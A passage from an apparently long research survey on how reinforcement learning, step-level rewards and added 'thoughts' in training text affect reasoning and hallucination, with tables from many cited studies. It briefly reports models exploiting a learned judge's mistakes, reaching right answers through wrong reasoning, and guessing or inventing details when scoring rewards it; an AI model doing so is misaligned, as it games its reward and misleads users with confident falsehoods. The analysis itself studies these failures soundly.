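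Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's choices account for its improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

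| How the answer was produced | Correct on a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, base model's own top choice where the two differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top choice where the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The base model recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training when 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. Starting its answers with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the gain. The word seems to make the base model reason at length instead of calculating immediately. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain, so the choice of later tokens depends on the problem.

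For instance, one of the problems asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$. One factor gives 51 pairs and the other gives 67, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Counting that pair twice gives 118. In the published example, the base model misses the overlap, while the trained model checks for it.

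Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems solved within 256 attempts. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%, so training had removed some variety that the mixture kept. Within 16 attempts, however, the trained model solved 40.0% of the problems and the base model 30.0%. The experiment used one main model and one kind of problem. A few borrowed tokens can also carry a lot of information, because everything the base model writes afterwards builds on them.

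These results fit the arithmetic of sampling. If a base model takes the right approach in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 8% of the time, which gives training something to reinforce. If it takes the right approach in only one attempt in ten thousand, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learned a new action once training had included enough groups in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number before training, and it held for several model sizes and versions of the algorithm.

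The evidence therefore supports a position between the two original ones. Rewarding right answers mostly makes a model favor approaches it already uses occasionally, and the gains can be very large. The model can also combine approaches in new ways, and long training on varied tasks makes this more likely. Steps it almost never takes have to come from elsewhere, such as its training text. Bansal and colleagues found that training on 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics-heavy text increased the benefit of reinforcement learning on MATH, but using a model four times as large did not. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) uses a model's failed attempts to find the states it can't recover from, then continues pretraining on text that passes through those states. This improved accuracy where reinforcement learning alone had stalled.

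### Rewarding every step

An outcome reward also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. STaR reports that making GPT-J's attempts more random, to collect more successes, produced more right answers from wrong reasoning and made the trained models worse. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense. The problem is worse for questions with few options, because a model guessing between yes and no is right half the time whatever reasoning it writes.

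In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) counted wrong final answers on GSM8K and had people check the reasoning behind the right ones. Supervising only the final answer gave about as few wrong answers as supervising every step, with much less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, either from people or from a reward model that had learned to approximate human feedback. Their best methods reduced wrong answers from 16.8% in earlier work to 12.7%, and reasoning errors behind right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

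Judging the steps added little to benchmark scores in that study. It mattered for anyone who wanted to rely on the written reasoning, though sound reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score of a long solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

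The reward model trained on step labels chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on final answers scored 72.4%, and taking the most common answer scored 69.6%. The two reward models had different training sets, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that matched them. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their result therefore shows that step labels make a reward model better at judging solutions, but not that rewarding a model's steps improves its own reasoning.

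DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing DeepSeek-R1, but gave it up. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is right. Automatic labels weren't good enough for this, while human labelling doesn't scale. The model can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more computation. Checking only a final numerical answer avoids nearly all of these problems.

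A common way to label reasoning steps automatically is to have a model continue from each step several times and check how often it gets the right answer. This method can mark wrong steps as correct. In the drug trial from the start of this report, if someone misreads the two figures as 33 and 25, the continuations still reach the right answer, 8, so both misreadings are labeled correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reported that models trained on such labels were worse judges than models trained on labels from people or from a language model that reads the steps.

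DeepSeek later returned to judging the reasoning for problems that have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to grade whole proofs and used the grades to reward the model that writes them. Grading the whole proof avoids having to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Outcome rewards were still the usual choice for ordinary mathematics questions in 2026, and both Bansal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used them.

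### What carries over to added thoughts

STaR works most like thought-augmented training. Each round ends with ordinary next-token training on text that contains thoughts written by an earlier version of the student. The important difference is that STaR keeps thoughts that led to a known answer, while most web pages, like the one about the rediscovered pigeon, have no answer to check.

In Quiet-STaR and RLP, the model writes its own thoughts about ordinary text, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher's knowledge, which is the main doubt about the results of Wang and colleagues. The gains add to the evidence from Ruan and colleagues that thinking about text can itself teach a model something. But they probably overstate what imitation would achieve, because RLP rewards the thoughts that improve a prediction, while a student model copying a teacher gets no such feedback. In the RLP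 experiments, 6 billion tokens of plain training on reasoning-heavy text raised the average by less than 4 points, while rewarding the model's own thoughts with similar compute raised it by more than 9.

The results of Dong and colleagues are less relevant, because their model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. DeepSeek-R1's own scores are also indirect evidence, because they come from a large model that practised on questions with known answers, which added thoughts don't provide. DeepSeek's distillation experiment is more relevant, since the student model learned by copying written reasoning, but that reasoning was for selected problems and came from one of the best models of its time.

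If rewards can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, which is disputed, then adding thoughts to the training text could supply approaches that the model would otherwise never try. Tan and colleagues' Llama model gained more from the final rewards after training on thoughts than after training on plain text, which fits this idea. Nobody has yet shown that it gained more because the thoughts contained approaches it had lacked.

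Zhang and colleagues' result with "Alright" suggests a simpler explanation that experimenters should rule out. A teacher's thoughts tend to open in a few stock ways, and a student may improve largely because learning one of these openings triggers reasoning it could already do. Researchers could easily check this by making the model trained on plain text begin its answers with the same words.

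## Why should added thoughts reduce hallucination, and has it been shown?

The simplest argument is that a model trained to check what it reads will also check what it writes. In Westerberg's drug trial, for example, it might subtract the placebo result before stating the drug's effect. This only works if the thought comes before the claim, or if the model goes back and corrects itself. The model also needs some way to notice the error. It can redo a subtraction, but if it has learned a wrong date, checking may only produce the same date again.

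Xu and colleagues make a different argument, about association. Ordinary training treats every next word alike, so a model learns which words tend to occur together, whether or not one follows from the other. In their illustration, a passage implies that Bruce Lee missed an event because lunch ran until 2 pm and there was no later flight. GPT-4-Turbo, asked whether he was absent from a campus event in August 1964, replied that he was there and described the kung fu he demonstrated. Xu and colleagues blame words that often appear near Lee's name. (The example is a loose one, since the flight in the passage was to Hong Kong and the passage never mentions a campus.)

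Their remedy is to tell the model which words it could have worked out from the context. The added thought explains how the context determines a word, or is just "unpredictable" if it doesn't. In the Bruce Lee passage, this label comes before "martial arts education" because the meeting's subject can't be inferred from the earlier text. A model trained on many such labels might learn to distinguish what a text establishes from what only sounds right.

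A broader version of the argument is that models should make fewer mistakes of every kind, including false statements, if they learn metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. People pause before a doubtful step, notice that two of their conclusions conflict, and decide when a question deserves a second look. They do much of this automatically, which is one more reason published text leaves it out. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared the reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent much more of their effort managing their own thinking, while the models often rechecked claims they had already verified.

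That finding supports this explanation of hallucination but makes it harder to reduce hallucination with added thoughts, because the student model would learn metacognition from a teacher model that may be poor at it.

### Asking a model to check itself

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think2*, tested whether a model makes fewer errors when the prompt tells it to plan its answer, monitor its reasoning and evaluate the result. They took these phases from the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. Compared with asking for the answer directly, the prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score from 49.6% to 51.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 49.9% to 50.7% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Those gains amount to about 13 and 6 more correct answers, respectively. On GSM8K, the same prompt lowered the Llama model's score from 80.7% to 69.6%.

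With the self-checking prompt, the Qwen model in the study improved its answer after half of its errors, compared with 16% under the other prompts. But these percentages come from just 24 and 43 errors, respectively, and the problems were in mathematics and logic, where a model can find a mistake by rereading its work. Human judges also found the self-checking answers more trustworthy in 84% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This shows that the reasoning looked more careful, which could make false answers more persuasive as well as true ones.

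Elenjical and colleagues changed only the prompt, which they list as a limitation. Their results suggest that 8-billion-parameter models can sometimes catch errors when told to look for them, but don't show that training on thoughts would make a model look for errors without being told to. *Mirroring the Mind* (2026) trains models to use metacognitive strategies, and reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The higher accuracy could mean that the models made fewer false statements, or only that fewer of their lines of reasoning failed before reaching an answer.

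### Facts that thinking cannot supply

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

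Written reasoning fixes the second error because the answer is in the question. Nothing in a person's name determines their birthday, so reasoning can't produce it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the paper, similarly contrasts such facts with spelling and matching brackets. Large models rarely get spelling and brackets wrong because both follow patterns that can be learned from other examples.

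Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that state a fact appearing only once in the training data. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a model trained only to predict this text should give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time, if the questions cover people in the same proportions as the corpus.

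Facts seen only once matter, even if a model can memorise them, because they indicate how many facts the corpus has missed. If a fifth of the statements so far are each the only one about a particular person, the next statement has roughly a one-in-five chance of being about somebody new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that names a date for a new person will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

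The exact bound for birthdays is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in its training text. With 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is 18%. With one million examples they take away more than 12 points, and the guarantee falls below 8%. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that the training text contains no errors, and that each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know". It then holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form, without questions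 or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Adding thoughts doesn't remove this limit. The theorem covers any procedure that turns the $N$ examples into a model, which includes writing thoughts about the examples before training on them, as long as the teacher has no information beyond the corpus. A teacher with more information can include birthdays missing from the corpus in its thoughts. The student would then hallucinate less because it had learned more facts, and a plain list of those birthdays would have had the same effect.

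A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output doesn't resemble the text it learned from. The pretraining loss penalizes this kind of miscalibration, so the limit applies most directly to base models, and later training can get around it.

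The training text could also include more abstentions, which would lower the singleton rate because it counts only examples that give an answer. If "I don't know" replaced the date in half of those 20 million one-off statements, the rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the guaranteed minimum would fall with it. Thoughts could therefore reduce hallucination by teaching a model to admit ignorance, even though they can't teach it the birthdays.

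### Why models learn to guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers usually judge their models by tests that discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The *Nature* version of their paper is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

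They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth it when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at the 75% threshold, and to lose a full point at the 90% threshold. It should answer in one case and abstain in the other.

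The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might get 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, while another gets 35 right and 15 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 50. The first model has higher accuracy, 40% to 35%, but makes four times as many false statements. With a 50% threshold, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the first scores −20 and the second scores 20.

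Nearly all the benchmark gains reported so far for thought-augmented training are gains in accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the models guessed less. Outcome rewards favour guessing just as accuracy scores do, which is one reason to examine separately how often reasoning models hallucinate.

### Whose doubt does the student learn?

Even if a teacher's thoughts often express honest doubt, that doubt reflects gaps in the teacher's knowledge, which may differ from the student's. A large model that has learned a scientist's birthday will write a confident thought about it, and a small student that never learned the date will be trained to sound confident too. The student may also learn to express doubt about facts it has already learned. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on facts new to it first lowered its hallucination rate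 and later raised it. Added thoughts could have the same effect when they introduce facts the student hasn't learned.

Xu and colleagues' labels partly avoid this problem, because whether a context determines the next word depends mostly on the context. But in their training text, the actual next word still follows the label "unpredictable". In an obituary, for example, the exact date of birth would follow the label. A student that copies this pattern learns to flag a guess and then make it anyway. The flag could still warn a reader who sees it, and a wrong answer with a clear warning is arguably not a hallucination. To teach the student to abstain instead, the training text would have to stop at the label or continue with something like "the date isn't given".

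Developers could also match the doubt a student model expresses to what it knows, either by testing its knowledge or by rewarding it for expressing the right amount of confidence, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

### A direct test with thoughts about single words

Xu and colleagues tested their method on hallucination benchmarks as well as reasoning benchmarks. They took 3,000 documents from a collection of mathematical web pages and 3,000 from a general web corpus, totaling about 8 million tokens, and picked 15 words at random from each document. They gave GPT-4o only the text before each word, and it wrote a thought about what should come next and made a guess.

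A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the thought with the real word. If the guess was right, the word counted as an exact match. If the thought didn't name the word but was consistent with it, the word counted as "soft consistent". An example is a predicted length of time between a few minutes and three hours when the text says "2 hours". The remaining words counted as unpredictable, apart from trivial ones such as "the", which the researchers filtered out.

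GPT-4o-mini also cut each thought to about 15 words. It could see the real word when it shortened thoughts for soft-consistent words, so some hindsight entered the thoughts at this stage. The final corpus contained 73,030 thoughts and 9.8 million tokens. In about a quarter of the 200 examples that people checked, GPT-4o-mini had approved a thought that didn't really lead to the word.

Xu and colleagues trained base models on this corpus for 100 updates and compared them with models trained on the same documents without thoughts. They tested three models in the first version of the paper, in October 2024, and added Qwen2.5 and Falcon in the version for the 2025 NAACL conference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HaluEval is a benchmark that uses genuine and fabricated answers, and the last two columns show averages over four reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

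| Model | TruthfulQA, plain text | TruthfulQA, with thoughts | HaluEval, plain text | HaluEval, with thoughts | Reasoning, plain text | Reasoning, with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 47.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 43.5 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
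| Falcon-7B | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 24.2 | 26.8 |

Every model did better with added thoughts on both hallucination benchmarks. Llama-3-8B gained the most, with 13.3 points on TruthfulQA and 7.8 on HaluEval. Its TruthfulQA gain is about 109 extra correct answers out of 817, too many to be luck. Average reasoning scores also rose, but unevenly. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B rose from 17.3% to 40.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.9% to 11.7%.

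One published example shows an error that the thoughts can prevent. Asked what happens to your pants if you tell a lie, the model trained on plain text invents a "pants on fire test" and concludes that your pants will be set on fire. The model trained with thoughts first writes that the question is humorous, then answers that nothing happens. On TruthfulQA, the Llama-3 model with thoughts wrote 96 tokens per answer, compared with 118 for the plain model, so extra computation doesn't explain its gain.

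Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Llama-2-7B beat its plain-text counterpart on the two hallucination benchmarks only when the corpus included the unpredictable words. This is the best evidence that the labels work as intended, although that model gained only 1.6 points on HaluEval. On GSM8K, the models did best with thoughts for exact matches alone. A useful further test would be to insert the word "unpredictable" at random places in the text. If the gain remained, it couldn't come from learning which words a context determines.

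Shortening the thoughts had a less consistent effect. Llama-3-8B scored almost the same on TruthfulQA with the original long thoughts as with the short ones (42.8% against 43.3%), but 5 points lower on HaluEval. On CommonsenseQA, the model did slightly worse with the long thoughts than with plain text.

### What the scores measure

Both hallucination benchmarks were multiple-choice in this experiment, and the prompt told the model to choose only from the lettered options. Learning to abstain would therefore not have raised a model's score, and might have lowered it. False statements in the reasoning before the final letter don't affect the scores either. The scores measure how often a model picks the true option from a list, which is related to, but not the same as, how often it makes things up when writing freely.

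The HaluEval results are especially hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues say in their appendix that they converted yes-or-no benchmarks into multiple choice, but they don't give the number of options for HaluEval. Two seems likely, since the test is to tell genuine answers from fabricated ones. If so, random guessing would score about 50%, all five plain-text models scored below chance, and Llama-3-8B with thoughts scored about the same as chance. Llama-3-8B's rise from 43.3% to 51.1% could then be entirely due to the model giving a readable answer more often.

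Wang and colleagues' MMLU scores raised the same doubt, and other results in this paper are consistent with it. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%, but the plain-text versions of Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B scored 44.7% and 42.7%. In the published examples from CommonsenseQA, the plain-text model's answers ramble without reaching a conclusion.

Xu and colleagues checked whether formatting explained the gain, using 200 outputs from Mistral-7B on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a science test. The plain-text model gave its answer in the proper format 91% of the time. The model with thoughts did so only 79% of the time but scored higher on both tests, so formatting can't explain Mistral-7B's gain on them. The check didn't cover either hallucination benchmark, or Llama-3-8B, which had the largest gains.

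Better general reasoning, or more practice at answering questions, could also raise the hallucination scores without specifically making a model more truthful. Llama-3-8B gained the most on both the reasoning and the hallucination benchmarks, and Falcon-7B gained the least on both. This pattern would be expected if both improvements had the same cause, but five models are too few to tell. The experiment also lacks a control in which GPT-4o contributes the same amount of ordinary text. The thoughts total only about a million tokens, which is too few to teach a model many facts but perhaps enough to teach it some of GPT-4o's way of answering.

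The TruthfulQA result is still evidence for the theory, since the predicted improvement appeared in five base models when compared with controls trained on the same documents. A stronger test would ask the same pairs of models open questions, some of them unanswerable, and count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. Scoring the results with Kalai and colleagues' penalty at several thresholds would then show whether the model trained on thoughts answers more questions correctly or abstains more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

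## Do models trained to reason hallucinate less?

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and outputs "I don't know" for the other 30. Model B gets 60 right and 38 wrong, and declines only 2. B seems to have learned more facts, though some of its extra right answers may be lucky guesses. It also makes nearly twice as many false statements.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
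|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 20% | 38% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 29% | 39% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 95% |

When one model gives both more right answers and more wrong answers than another, researchers will judge it more factual if they count right answers and less factual if they count wrong ones. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models comes from this difference in measurement.

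Some of OpenAI's models have differed in the same way. The company's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, which OpenAI explained by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, answering 36% correctly and hallucinating on 48%. OpenAI had trained all three models to reason, so these figures can't show how that training affects hallucination.

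Reasoning models can decline to answer instead of guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a later reasoning model, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

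### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models let the user switch thinking on or off. Comparing the two settings keeps the model's size, training data and access to search the same, so any difference comes from the thinking. The comparison doesn't show what reasoning training changed, because the model has had that training in both settings.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The models answered from memory, without search, on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and another 1,000 questions built from simple templates. All three answered more questions correctly with thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 20.6% to 27.9% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 56.9% on the template questions. Thinking didn't clearly help more on SimpleQA questions labelled as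 needing several steps than on the others, so it seems to help mainly with recalling facts.

It does this partly by recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man with thinking switched off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model still answered correctly with thinking off.

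Extra computation also helps. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it scored 26.2% and 55.4% on the two tests, keeping most of the gain from real thinking. It scored lower when the sentence appeared only once. On the SimpleQA questions, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens. The content of the thoughts mattered more when the model had many attempts at each question, and in that setting a short list of facts taken from its reasoning recovered most of the gain.

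The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning traces. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could explain part of this gap, since they produce both false facts and wrong answers.

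To allow for that, the researchers compared the two kinds of trace within each question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line, which had a slope of about 0.85 on both tests. They take a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts lower the success rate. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of the rates are based on as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates for traces without false facts would lower the slope even if false facts did no harm.

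Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model also answered four questions about it correctly more than half the time. For the Oasis fact, two questions asked where the band first played, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

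By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking, but only 11–12% with it. In models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This fits the argument that reasoning can't supply a birthday the model never learned. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

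This is good evidence that thinking reduces false answers to questions of this kind. Fewer than 5% of responses were only partly right or gave no answer that could be graded right or wrong, so most of the additional right answers must have replaced wrong ones. But the prompt asked for only the answer, which probably discouraged the models from declining, and every question had an answer that the strongest models had usually stored.

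Thinking for longer doesn't keep reducing errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that, for most of 14 reasoning models, more thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy or lower hallucination on questions they had to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it thought for longer. In some long reasoning traces, the models invented details that supported an answer they already favoured. The kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, on trivia and search-engine questions, four reasoning models reasoned better about stored facts when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step.

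### Models before and after reasoning training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with related models that lacked reasoning training. It grouped the reasoning models by training method, which was imitation of long reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of right answers for some of the pairs. TriviaQA is an older and easier set of factual questions than SimpleQA.

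| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then rewards | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Rewards only | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
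| Rewards only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. However, they measured only accuracy, so they would rate model B in the opening example as less prone to hallucination than model A. They also counted it as a hallucination when a model repeated itself until it ran out of space, although it never gave an answer.

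The evidence for the full sequence is also weaker than it looks. Two of the four pairs compare the reasoning model with a related model that wasn't its starting point, and a third compares Qwen3-32B with itself, with thinking on and off. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its own base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. The three groups differ in model size, training data and developer. Yao and colleagues trained none of the models and call for experiments with stricter controls.

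The losses in the other two groups are easier to attribute to the training, because most of those pairs start from the right base model. Developers train these models mainly on mathematics and other formal problems, so forgetting could explain the losses, but the amount of change in the parameters doesn't predict the loss. On average, the parameters of GLM-4-Z1-32B moved more than three times as far from their starting values as those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, yet accuracy rose in GLM-4-Z1-32B and fell in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

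Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models hallucinated more after reasoning training, including after the full training sequence. They compared six pairs of models on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, and hallucination rates rose on all three tests. On TruthfulQA and HalluQA, the models wrote answers and another model judged whether those were true. On HaluEval, the models were asked which of two answers was correct.

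Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning for the hallucinations, but only two of their six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had received it. The other four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. According to Yao and colleagues, at least two of those four started from base models, while Li and Ng compared them with instruction-tuned versions. Some of the difference may therefore come from instruction tuning that the imitating models never had.

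Both studies compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and they got opposite results. R1 recalled more facts in the tests by Yao and colleagues but hallucinated more in those by Li and Ng. These results can both be true, because recalling an obscure name is a different task from rejecting a popular misconception or a plausible wrong answer. Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. Because the sample included only questions that R1 got wrong, it can't show how often reasoning corrected an answer. In their survey, Hu and colleagues treat the effect of the full sequence as unsettled.

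### Questions that have no answer

A model can recall more facts and still fail to notice that a question can't be answered. For example, if someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs, the model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that can't be answered as asked. Some lack necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

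One study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On average, the reasoning models abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate on answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, they sometimes invented it and solved the resulting problem.

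These pairs are better matched than most in the other studies, because each reasoning model has the same size and pretraining as the model it came from. An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response abstained, so small differences may not mean much. Both reasoning models learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so the 24% does not directly show the effect of training with rewards.

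To isolate the effect of rewards, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open series whose developers released the model after each stage of training. The model abstained less often just after reinforcement learning than just before it. The developers had rewarded it for solving mathematics problems correctly and following checkable instructions, neither of which trains a model to admit ignorance. Abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during the earlier fine-tuning, so rewards weren't the only cause.

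More thinking didn't make s1.1 abstain more often either. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The results for o1 were mixed. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved, but their responses don't.

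In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", and kept those that didn't appear in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. They counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. The table shows the percentage hallucination rates for invented technical terms.

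| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
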